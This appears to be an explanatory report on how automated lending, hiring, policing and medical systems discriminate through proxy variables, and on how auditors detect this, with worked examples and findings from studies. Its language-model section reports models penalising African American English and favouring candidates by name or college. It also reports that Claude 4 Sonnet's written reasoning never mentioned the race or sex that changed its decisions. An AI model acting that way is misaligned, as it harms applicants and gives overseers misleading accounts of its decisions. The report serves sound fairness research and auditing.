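# Proxy variables and the limits of fairness metrics in algorithmic decision systems

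## What do automated decision systems do, and what counts as discrimination?

An automated decision system is a computer program that makes a decision about a person, or prepares one for an official to approve. Banks use these systems to decide whom to lend to, employers to sort job applications, public agencies to process benefit claims, and hospitals to choose patients for extra care. Some courts consult them when deciding whether to grant bail. Most of these systems compare an organisation's records about a person with records of earlier people to estimate how the new case will turn out.

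Law and ethics restrict the role that traits such as race, sex, age and disability may play in such decisions. These traits are called *protected attributes*. A system can put one racial group or one sex at a disadvantage even without data on race or sex, because other data carry the same information. To detect this, researchers have devised fairness metrics, statistical tests that compare a system's results across groups. The tests conflict with one another, and a system can pass one and still do harm.

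Some systems make decisions on their own, while others only advise the person who decides. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) argues that many of the risks of discrimination are similar in both cases. A bank employee who sees a computer's assessment of a customer may lack the time or skill to reach a different conclusion, and may be glad to avoid responsibility by following the computer. Psychologists call the tendency to follow a computer's advice *automation bias*.

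### Where such systems are in use

More figures are available on hiring than on other uses of these systems. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Many of them buy from the same few vendors. As of May 2023, more than 60% of the hundred largest US companies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. Resume Genius (2026), a company that sells résumé services, surveyed 1,500 US hiring managers and members of hiring teams. Of these, 87% said they used AI in at least one part of recruitment, and 58% said they used it to screen résumés.

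It is much less clear how often a machine rejects someone on its own. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of surveyed hiring managers said AI rejects applicants automatically before a person reviews them. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* covers another 2026 survey, in which only 6% said AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review, while 19% said AI screens out some candidates under rules set by people. The gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. A manager who sets a minimum requirement and lets the software apply it could honestly answer either way.

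Banks use AI for credit scoring and to assess individuals' creditworthiness, according to the EBA (2025), the European Union's banking authority. In Britain, 75% of financial firms were using AI by late 2024, up from 58% two years earlier, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). That figure covers uses from fraud detection to drafting documents, so it is only an upper limit on the share of firms using AI for lending. Zuiderveen Borgesius lists decisions on pensions, housing assistance and unemployment benefits as public-sector uses, but does not count the agencies involved.

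### One application, from past cases to a decision

A bank that lends to individuals, for example, begins with its past loans. For each past borrower, it has a set of *inputs*, written X, such as income, postcode and repayment history. It also has a recorded *outcome*, written Y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. Each borrower also has protected attributes, written A, whether or not the bank has recorded them.

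The bank or its vendor then runs a machine-learning program on these files to find patterns that link X to Y. This step is called *training*, and it produces a *model*, a formula that turns any new person's inputs into a number called the *score*, S. The score usually lies between 0 and 1, and the bank treats it as the probability that Y will be 1.

The model gives a new applicant a score of 0.83. The bank approves everyone above a *threshold* of 0.80, so the applicant gets the loan. We write the decision as D, with D = 1 for the favourable result. The bank has to choose the threshold, because the data don't determine it. If the bank raises it, fewer loans go bad, but the bank also turns away more people who would have repaid. It never finds out who they were, because people without a loan leave no repayment record.

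In lending, a high score helps the applicant, but in other settings it can hurt the person being scored. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) uses the example of a parole board that wants to predict which prisoners will be convicted again within five years of release. In that example, Y = 1 means a new conviction, and a high score is a reason to keep someone in prison.

The inputs X can be less obvious in real systems. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a vendor whose models screened about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The inputs came from how applicants played 12 or 16 short online games, rather than from résumés. The games were designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks.

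For each client, the company trained a model on at least 50 current employees in the role and a set of random profiles from its own database. So Y recorded whether a person was one of the employees chosen as examples, not how well anyone did the job. A high score meant an applicant played the games the way those employees did.

Scores above 0.5 became "recommend" and scores below it became "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications received "do not recommend". The employer formally made the final decision, but a position drew 2,404 applications on average, far too many to read by hand, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. In a system like this one, D is in practice the machine's recommendation.

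Somebody has to choose Y, and that choice can disadvantage some groups. Zuiderveen Borgesius, following Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, imagines an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work and so are late more often, a model trained on punctuality will score them lower, even where they do the job better than their colleagues. Sometimes Y is a record of past human decisions. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort its applicants, using its own earlier admissions decisions as the examples. Those decisions had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias.

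### Language models as screeners

A newer kind of screener skips much of this sequence. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a general-purpose text program that its developer has trained on very large amounts of writing. An employer can give it a job description and a résumé and ask it to assess the applicant. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies do this without adapting the model to the task. They add that business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to get.

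In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) turned 14 models into such screeners with only a prompt, which told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether a candidate should go on to a phone interview. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications to compare its answers for White-sounding and Black-sounding names. The models treated the two sets of names differently. The direction of the racial gap reversed between older and newer generations of models, so a result for one model is a poor guide to its successor.

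In the notation above, X is now the whole résumé, including the name unless someone removes it. D can come without a score. The employer has supplied no past cases, so it has no Y of its own to check the answers against. Castleman and colleagues worked around this by making pairs of résumés with a known right answer. They started from a résumé that met a job's stated requirements, then added or removed qualifications. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, picked the better candidate in 96% of the pairs, and many of the other models they tested scored below 95%.

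### Base rates, selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Comparisons between groups use three quantities. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the outcome that the model is built to predict. It is written P(Y = 1 | A = a), the probability that Y is 1 for people whose protected attribute has the value a. If 90 of every 100 borrowers in a group repay, its base rate is 0.90. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members who get the favourable decision, P(D = 1 | A = a). Its *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest selection rate.

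Suppose 400 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the system advances 240 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. US enforcement agencies have a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*. Under *Information on impact* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), they generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio in this example is below that threshold, and the system would have had to advance at least 48 women to meet it.

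The rule has exceptions on both sides. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. Bommasani and colleagues accordingly require two things before they flag a position: a ratio below 0.8, and a gap too large to put down to chance. For the second they compute

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ),

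where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups taken together. A value of at least 1.96 in either direction would turn up by luck only about one time in twenty if the system really selected both groups at the same rate. In the example, z is about 2.7, so the gap counts. With 20 men and 20 women, of whom 12 and 9 advance, the rates and the ratio stay exactly the same, but z drops to about 0.95. A gap of that size could easily be luck.

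Pooling decisions across jobs can also hide adverse impact in some of them. Across all pymetrics applications, the selection rates were 58.3% for White applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic applicants, 53.3% for Asian applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio among these four groups is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, comfortably above the line. Under US guidelines, however, adverse impact is assessed separately for each job. Bommasani and colleagues did this, correcting for the number of tests, and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants had gone to those positions.

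An impact ratio uses only A and D, not Y, so it cannot show whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well or repaid the loan. Other fairness metrics do use Y. The four-fifths rule is also under political pressure. The law firm Ogletree reported in 2026 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, intends to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule.

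### Direct and indirect discrimination

*Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, as when a lender refuses an applicant for being a woman. European Union law generally allows no defence that the treatment was justified, as *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out, so a directly discriminatory algorithm will usually be unlawful. The nearest US term is *disparate treatment*.

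*Indirect discrimination* means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. A minimum height for a job applies to everyone but excludes far more women than men, so it is lawful only if the employer can show a good reason. The rough US counterpart is *disparate impact*.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguishes disparate treatment, which concerns how a model reaches its decisions, from disparate impact, which concerns how those decisions affect different groups. An impact ratio is therefore relevant mainly to indirect discrimination, and it can't prove even that by itself, because the employer may still justify the procedure. Using sex as an input to lower women's scores is clearly direct discrimination. Lawyers disagree about whether the same is true of a model that uses a variable closely tied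 to sex instead of sex itself.

### Three things called a proxy

That "something" is usually called a proxy. The word causes much confusion because researchers use it for three different things. Tschantz's parole board can illustrate all of them.

The board leaves race out of its data but includes the postcode where each prisoner lived before prison. Where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, the postcode carries information about race. In the rest of this report, *proxy* means an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected attribute. Several inputs that each seem harmless may together identify a group quite well.

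The board also wants to know who will commit another crime, but no file contains that, because some people reoffend without being arrested and courts convict some innocent people. The board predicts new convictions instead. Many authors call the conviction record a proxy for crime, though Tschantz separates this kind of "proxying" from the subject of his paper. This report uses the term *substitute outcome* for the recorded quantity that a model predicts in place of the one that matters. Substitute outcomes are a problem with Y, so a system can have this problem even if X contains no information about race.

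Finally, an auditor who wants to compare the board's decisions across racial groups may find that nobody recorded the prisoners' race. This problem is common; about 60% of the pymetrics applicants, for example, had no race on record. The auditor may then guess each person's race from their surname and address. That guess is also called a proxy, as in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022), but *estimated group membership* is a clearer term.

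A more accurate proxy is helpful in two of these cases and a problem in the third. The more closely convictions track crime, the less harm comes from using them in its place, and an auditor who can estimate race more accurately gets a better audit. But the more accurately a postcode predicts race, the less the board has achieved by deleting race from its files. The same data can have both effects, since a surname and an address that let an auditor estimate someone's race would give a model the same information.

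## How can a system discriminate by race or sex without being told either?

Organisations that want to avoid discrimination often delete race and sex from their data before they train a model. Researchers call this *fairness through unawareness*. It works if the remaining inputs carry little information about who belongs to which group, or if knowing the group wouldn't help predict the outcome. Otherwise the model can still score one group lower than another.

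### Redundant encoding

Sometimes a single input reveals a person's group, as a first name usually reveals sex. More often, many inputs each contain a little of the information. *Redundant encoding* means that the data still contain a protected attribute after someone deletes its column, because other columns together contain the same information.

A system can infer a person's group by combining many inputs that are each only weakly related to it. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the answer to each of a set of yes-or-no questions is yes for 55% of group A and 45% of group B. A guess based on one answer is right 55% of the time. If the answers are independent of one another within each group, a guess based on the majority of 25 answers is right about 69% of the time. With 100 answers the figure is 84%, and with 1,000 it is 99.9%.

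Barocas and Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014; published in the California Law Review in 2016) that discrimination by data mining is almost always unintentional. Because no programmer chose it, its source is hard to find and to explain to a court. Deleting every suspicious input is not an easy solution, because accurate predictions often need inputs that correlate with protected attributes. Barocas pointed out in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (2019) that it is not obvious how strong the correlation must be to cause concern, or how relevant an input must be to justify using it anyway.

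The arithmetic above assumes independent inputs, but real inputs overlap. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) used the records of about 5.2 million US patients who had reported their race to test how well a model could predict it. They started with names and addresses, then added over 1,000 other inputs, such as diagnoses, allergies, insurance and vital signs. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The added inputs raised the average AUC across racial groups only from 0.893 to 0.907.

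Adding more data therefore does not always reveal much more about race, and Cheng and colleagues still found considerable uncertainty with every input included, especially for small groups. But 0.893 is already high, and a dataset with names and addresses reveals most of what it can about race even without diagnoses. It is also hard to guess which inputs matter. Cheng and colleagues cite research on Boston mortgage applications in which ordinary credit-pricing inputs predicted race better than ZIP codes did.

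### How the effect moves to the proxy

A model that could work out someone's group will make use of that only if the group helps to predict the recorded outcome. Statisticians know what happens then as *omitted-variable bias*. Let Y be 1 if a borrower defaults, Z be 1 if the borrower lives in a certain postcode, and A be 1 for members of group A. Suppose the records follow

Y = α + βZ + γA + error,

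where the error averages zero for every combination of Z and A. Here β is the postcode's own effect and γ is the effect of group membership. "Effect" means only a difference in the records when the other variable stays the same, whatever its cause.

Now delete A and train the model on Z alone. The average outcome is α + β + γ·P(A = 1 | Z = 1) inside the postcode and α + γ·P(A = 1 | Z = 0) outside it. The weight w that the model learns for the postcode is the difference between the two:

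w = β + γδ, where δ = P(A = 1 | Z = 1) − P(A = 1 | Z = 0).

The learned weight is the proxy's own effect plus the attribute's effect, γ, multiplied by the association between the two. Deleting the attribute leaves γ in the data, and the postcode's weight then includes part of it.

Suppose a town has two postcodes, North and South, with 1,000 borrowers each. Group A makes up 80% of borrowers in North and 20% in South. In both postcodes, the bank has recorded defaults by 20% of group A borrowers and 10% of group B borrowers.

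| Postcode | Group A | Group B | Defaults in A | Defaults in B | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 200 | 160 | 20 | 18% |
| South | 200 | 800 | 40 | 80 | 12% |

A model given only the postcode predicts 18% for everyone in North and 12% for everyone in South. With β = 0, γ = 0.10 and δ = 0.60, the formula gives the same 6-point gap (w = 0.06). Yet moving from South to North would not change anyone's risk.

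If the bank rejects everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, it rejects everyone in North, which is 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The selection rates are then 20% for group A and 80% for group B, so the impact ratio is 0.25, far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

The model predicts the correct overall rate for each postcode but the wrong rate for both groups within it. Members of group B in North get a score of 18%, although their group's rate is 10%, and the bank refuses them loans because of who their neighbours are. If the model had used group membership, the bank would have rejected everyone in group A and nobody in group B, so deleting that attribute reduced the disparity here. The reduction gets smaller as postcode becomes a better proxy for group. If group A made up 95% of North and 5% of South, the predictions would be 19.5% and 10.5%, and the bank would reject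 95% of group A.

Prince and Schwarcz (2023) use the term *proxy discrimination* for cases like this, in which a neutral practice is useful to a firm at least partly because it disadvantages a protected group. They stress that the firm may not know why the practice is useful, just as the bank sees only that postcode predicts default.

### Where the difference between the groups comes from

The formula works the same way whatever causes the 10-point gap between the groups, but what the bank could do about the gap depends heavily on the cause.

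Members of group A may really default more often because they earn less or have smaller savings. More accurate records would not remove such a gap. Barocas and Selbst warn that the useful regularities found by data mining can be "preexisting patterns of exclusion and inequality".

Or the records may be biased, as the British medical school's admissions decisions were. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, deliberately introduced this bias into seven datasets. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones in the training data and left the test data alone. Among people who really had the favourable outcome, they then compared how often the model correctly predicted it in each group.

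One of their models predicted who earns over $50,000. With accurate records, the gap between men and women was 8 percentage points. It grew to 21 points when the researchers relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners, and to 55 when they relabelled all of them. In a dataset on employment, the same kind of relabelling moved the racial gap only from 5 points to 9, a change that could be due to chance.

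Differences in proxy strength explain much of the contrast. In the income data, the other inputs predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93, while in the employment data they predicted race with an AUC of only 0.68. When proxies are strong, false records about one group mostly lower that group's scores, but when a model can hardly tell the groups apart, they lower the scores of both.

Unequal sample sizes are another common explanation. Training usually minimises total error, so a model may fit the larger group's patterns at the smaller group's expense. Ceccon and colleagues found less support for this than they expected. When they removed the disadvantaged group from the training data entirely, the gap between groups grew significantly in only two of eight tests. This result may not hold for every use, since leaving a group out should matter more where its members follow a different pattern from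 everyone else. But it suggests that adding records from a group will not help much if those records are biased.

Finally, a system's earlier decisions can shape the data for its later ones. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of police who give extra attention to a neighbourhood with many immigrants but average crime. They record more crime there, and the records then seem to justify sending more officers.

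To illustrate this *feedback loop*, suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 offences a month, and the police record a share of each one's offences equal to its share of patrols. If one starts with 60% of the patrols, the police will record 60 offences there and 40 in the other. A program that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime will keep that split indefinitely, and no one could detect the mistake from the data. If the program favours the area with more recorded crime more strongly, giving it 80% of the patrols, the police will record 80 offences there and 20 in the other the next month.

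A similar problem occurs in lending but is harder to notice. Once the bank in the example stops lending in North, it can never learn that its group B applicants there were as reliable as those in South.

### Facebook's advertising tools

A lawsuit gave researchers a rare chance to compare a large commercial system with a version that did not use the protected attributes. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people and found other users who resembled them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook in 2018 over discrimination in housing ads. Under a 2019 settlement, Facebook introduced a modified tool for housing, credit and job ads, called Special Ad Audiences, which ignored age, gender, ZIP code, school, religious and political views, and some other profile fields.

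Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both tools the same lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records and showed the same ad to the audiences the tools produced. When the list contained only women, 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the ordinary tool were women, compared with 91.2% through the tool without gender. When the list contained only men, over 99% and over 95% were men, respectively. Age showed a similar pattern.

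Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which include race. They estimated what share of a large list of Black voters and a large list of white voters fell into each audience. The Special Ad audience built from Black voters included 62.3% of the Black list and 12.3% of the white list. The ordinary tool's audience included 61.0% and 16.0%, so the modified tool did no better on race. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on gender because most people in these audiences were on neither list and their race is unknown.

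Sapiezynski and colleagues also posed as an employer looking for people similar to its staff. They used accounts linked to Facebook's own work email addresses as the starting list. The job ad went to an audience that was 88% male, compared with 54% when they started from random users.

Some of the skew arises later, when Facebook decides which members of an audience will see an ad. The researchers showed job ads to one audience that they expected to be roughly balanced by sex. Women made up 72% of those who saw an ad for supermarket jobs, while men made up 66% of those who saw one for AI jobs. An advertiser could therefore start with a balanced audience and still reach mostly one sex. This does not undermine the comparison between the two tools, because both passed through the same delivery stage.

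### Race in medical images

Even inputs that experts consider neutral can be proxies. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists widely believed nobody could do. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including images from datasets they had not trained on, and 0.81 on mammograms.

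The team then looked for what the networks were using to predict race but could not find it. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and neither diagnoses nor breast density combined with age exceeded 0.61. The networks still beat chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, and they usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. A hospital therefore has no obvious feature to crop out of its images.

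Those networks were trained to predict race, but models trained only to detect disease also pick it up. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* froze such models, trained a small add-on to predict protected attributes from their internal values, and found substantial information about age, race and sex. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, did something similar with CheXzero, a chest X-ray model, and asked three experienced radiologists to judge the same 480 images. Black patients could be identified from the model's internal values with an AUC of 0.78, while the radiologists did little better than chance at identifying race. In a separate comparison, CheXzero had larger gaps between groups in missed diagnoses than radiologists did.

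Chest X-ray models can encode a patient's race without relying much on the linear part of that information to detect disease. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 X-rays from a Boston hospital. The internal values of six models distinguished Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83. When they subtracted the part of those values that race predicts linearly, the AUC for detecting ten findings, such as pneumonia, fell by an average of 0.0015. Subtracting the part that heart failure predicts linearly lowered it by 0.018, although the models encoded heart failure less clearly than race.

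Yet the models' accuracy did differ by race, with an average AUC gap of 0.069 between racial groups across nine models. The gap followed differences in how common each finding was in each group. Because the subtraction was linear, a more flexible program could still recover race from what remained, with an AUC of 0.91, so race could play some part that this method misses. Still, finding that a model encodes race is weak evidence that race causes its errors.

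### Dialect, names and colleges in language models

The grammar of a text can reveal which group its writer belongs to. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, studied African American English. One of their datasets paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect with standard American English versions that had the same meaning. They gave the texts to 12 language models, the newest being GPT-4, and asked about the writers without mentioning race.

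The models matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they favoured conviction 68.7% of the time for the dialect and 62.1% for standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English. No court works like this, so the results measure the models' associations and do not predict real verdicts.

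Asking the models openly about race would have missed the problem. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human feedback, using people's judgements to steer the models towards better answers. The adjectives these two models associated most strongly with African Americans were all positive when the researchers named the group, but all negative when dialect was the only cue.

Those models are now old, but researchers have continued to study the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) links it to several stages of training. Automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. Reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training, also often give the dialect lower scores. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026),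 models rated the writers of matched tweets either one at a time or in pairs. The bias was stronger when users asked for ratings in pairs, which is a concern for anyone who uses a model to compare applicants.

Names and colleges can also lead a model to favour Black or female candidates. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to decide whether candidates should get an interview and told them not to discriminate. When the prompts were simple, candidates with Black-sounding and White-sounding names did almost equally well. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of Meta's company culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Across the whole study, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured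 Black over White candidates and female over male candidates.

In another test, Karvonen and Marks used anonymised résumés and added one line about membership of a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). Open-source models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. Because a college also signals prestige and other things, the researchers checked whether race was responsible. In each model, they found the internal pattern that separated Black from White names in a different dataset, and neutralised it. The gap between the colleges shrank to a low level, which is good evidence that the models had been treating the college as a sign of race.

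The dialect and hiring experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't show whether a single model would both favour a Black-sounding name and penalise African American English. This is plausible, because Hofmann and colleagues found that models respond differently when a group is named than when it is only hinted at. If so, an employer who tests a model using only names could be falsely reassured.

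Reading a model's explanations is no substitute for testing its decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which altering only the candidate's apparent race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's written reasoning did not mention either attribute in any of the 63 cases.

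## How are proxies found, and what does removing them achieve?

Researchers widely condemn discrimination by proxy but disagree about what a proxy is. The definition determines which inputs a firm has to justify or remove. Under the broadest definition, almost every input in a large dataset is a proxy for something.

### What makes an input a proxy

Tschantz compared the definitions in earlier work and broke them into seven elements. Each is a relationship between an input, a protected attribute and the model's output. The table applies them to the bank from the previous section, which predicted default from postcode alone.

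| Element | What it means | In the bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The input carries information about the attribute | Group A makes up 80% of borrowers in North and 20% in South |
| Use | The model's output depends on the input | The predicted risk is 18% in North and 12% in South |
| Target unused | The model does not use the attribute itself | The bank deleted group membership |
| Impact | Decisions differ between groups | The bank approves 20% of group A and 80% of group B |
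| Consequential use | Using the input causes the impact | Without the postcode, everyone would get the same score |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the input because it reveals the attribute | Postcode predicts default only because the groups live in different places |
| Substitution | The model uses the input because the attribute is missing | With group membership in the data, the postcode's weight would fall to zero |

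The last three elements are harder to establish because they concern causes. For example, a model can use a proxy but have an unequal impact for an unrelated reason. Tschantz sets no cut-off, and argues that the term "proxy discrimination" fits better as more of the elements hold and as they hold more strongly.

All seven hold for the bank, so most definitions would make the postcode it uses a proxy. The definitions disagree about another of Tschantz's examples, in which a model predicts who will get sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test for the variant that causes it. The variant is more common in some racial groups than in others, so the test result correlates with race, and some authors call any correlated input a proxy. But the model uses the test because it detects the cause of the disease, and would still use it if race were in the data. Prince and Schwarcz require an input to be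 useful because of its link to the protected group, so on their definition this is not proxy discrimination. Tschantz agrees that the label would be odd here, however strong the correlation.

A definition from the US Federal Reserve leads to the same answer. It treats an input as a proxy only if its link with the outcome runs entirely through the protected attribute. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, objects that the same input can then be a proxy in one model and not in another. An employer that put the sickle cell test into a hiring model might well be using it as a stand-in for race. This is a problem for lenders, who often keep standing lists of inputs marked green, yellow or red.

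*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) uses a stricter notion of capacity, in which the input and the attribute must each predict the other. Tschantz illustrates it with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. The room a person uses is a proxy for sex. The locker number also reveals a person's sex, but it isn't a proxy because sex is a poor predictor of which locker someone uses. A model could still use the number to work out the room.

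### Proxies made of several inputs

An input that reveals nothing about a person's group on its own can reveal a lot when combined with another input. Suppose half of each group answers "yes" to each of two yes-or-no questions, but everyone in group A gives different answers to the two questions and everyone in group B gives the same answer to both. The two answers together always identify a person's group, even though neither helps on its own.

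Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, found traits that together revealed sex in a public dataset of German credit applicants. The dataset contained no single women seeking car loans, so "single" and "car loan" together implied a man. They describe an applicant whom a model rated a good risk. A short list of his traits guaranteed that rating. The list did not include sex, but it did include being single and wanting a car loan, so in this dataset it could apply only to men.

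A pattern like this may be an accident of one dataset, and searching for more produces false alarms. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and some will seem to reveal a group by chance. Tschantz calls this "proxy fishing" and suggests that auditors prioritize the proxies with the most capacity, or those that also have other elements from the table. It also matters how the model can combine its inputs, because a model that can only add them will have difficulty detecting a group that shows up only when two inputs are multiplied together.

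### Why averages miss revealing values

The usual way to screen a single input is to measure its association with the protected attribute. Correlation measures how steadily one quantity rises or falls with another. Mutual information measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about a person's group, averaged over everyone. Both can be close to zero even when one value of the input almost proves group membership, if few people have that value.

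Sharma simulated inputs for a population in which one group made up 20%. Sharma designed each input so that group members made up about 83% of its most revealing part. The table shows the highest group share that Sharma's method found, next to the two standard measures.

| Simulated input | Highest group share found | Correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group share rises steadily with the input | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.204 |
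| One revealing range in the middle | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.098 |
| One revealing value, held by 1% of people | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.009 |

A firm that screened inputs by correlation would catch the first and miss the second. But a flexible model can learn to treat people in that middle range differently from everyone else, which is enough to disadvantage them.

Sharma's test looks for the most revealing part of an input. It divides a numerical input into ranges, for instance ten with equal numbers of people, and takes each value of a categorical input separately. It then flags the input if group members make up at least a share T of the people in any range or value. T depends on the group's share of the whole population, π, and on the strength of evidence required, B. B is the number of times more common a range must be among members than among non-members. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in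 the range is a member are B times the odds for a person picked at random:

T / (1 − T) = B × π / (1 − π), so T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

With B = 19, T is 0.95 for a group that makes up half the population and about 0.37 for one that makes up 3%. If a firm used 0.95 for every group, the test would flag a range only if it were about 614 times as common among members of the smaller group as among everyone else.

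Sharma ran the test with B = 19 on a well-known US census dataset. It flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male, and both "wife" and work in private households, where 94% of the workers were women, as proxies for being female. It also flagged birth in the Philippines, China, India or Vietnam as a proxy for being Asian or a Pacific Islander. Mutual information gave a less useful ranking, placing birth in the United States above birth in any of those countries, even though only 1% of the US-born people were Asian or Pacific Islanders. Mutual information is an average, and birth in the United States affects it strongly because most people in the data were born there.

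The result depends heavily on B, which the firm chooses. In the bank example, North is 80% group A and the groups are the same size, so the postcode's B is only 4. The postcode would pass at B = 19, even though using it gave an impact ratio of 0.25. It would fail only in the more segregated version of the town, where North is 95% group A. Sharma suggests that firms choose B partly by looking at inputs that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, which differ clearly between groups. Those inputs are unlikely to fail a threshold set that way. Sharma works for Upstart, a US lending platform, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law article, suggests that lawmakers develop caps on "proxy power" over time, which would leave less to lenders.

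The test also covers only one input at a time, so several inputs could pass individually and still reveal the group together. With smaller ranges, the test can detect smaller pockets but flags more inputs by chance. Lenders often have to use estimated group membership, which makes the result less accurate. If the estimate gives every member a probability of 0.9 and every non-member 0.1, a range that is really 95% group members will appear to be 86%. Sharma lowers T to compensate. That correction fails if the estimate was based on the input being tested, as when a firm tests ZIP codes with estimates that rely on addresses.

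### Checking whether a model uses a proxy

Sharma's test measures capacity, and an input with high capacity does no harm in a model that doesn't use it. One way to check whether a model uses an input is to change that input, keep the others fixed, and see whether the output changes. A change shows that the model depends on the input, but not why.

An auditor can estimate how much of an input's weight comes from standing in for a protected attribute by training the model with and without that attribute and comparing the input's weight. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, give an invented example with 50 Black and 50 White defendants, in which a model predicts who will miss a court date. 80% of the Black defendants have a criminal record, compared with 30% of the White defendants. A record adds 70.7 percentage points to the predicted risk when the model excludes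 race and 54.1 when it includes race, so nearly a quarter of the record's weight in the first model came from standing in for race. The comparison is less reliable when two inputs carry the same information, because some training methods split the weight between them and others assign it to one almost arbitrarily.

Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, measure the same thing without retraining the insurance pricing model under study. They split an input's effect on the price into a direct part and a proxy part. For an attribute with two values, the proxy part is

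(change in the probability of belonging to the group) × (difference in expected cost between the groups).

If either factor is zero, there is no proxy effect. In the bank example, the product is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, which is all of the postcode's weight. Abootalebi and colleagues found weak but systematic proxy effects for gender in two sets of real insurance claims. An insurer could use a result like that to show a regulator that the problem is small.

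Both methods start from an input that someone already suspects. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson instead search the model's formula for parts that correlate closely with a protected attribute and also influence the output. This can uncover combinations of inputs that act as proxies and that nobody thought to test.

### Dropping or adjusting the input

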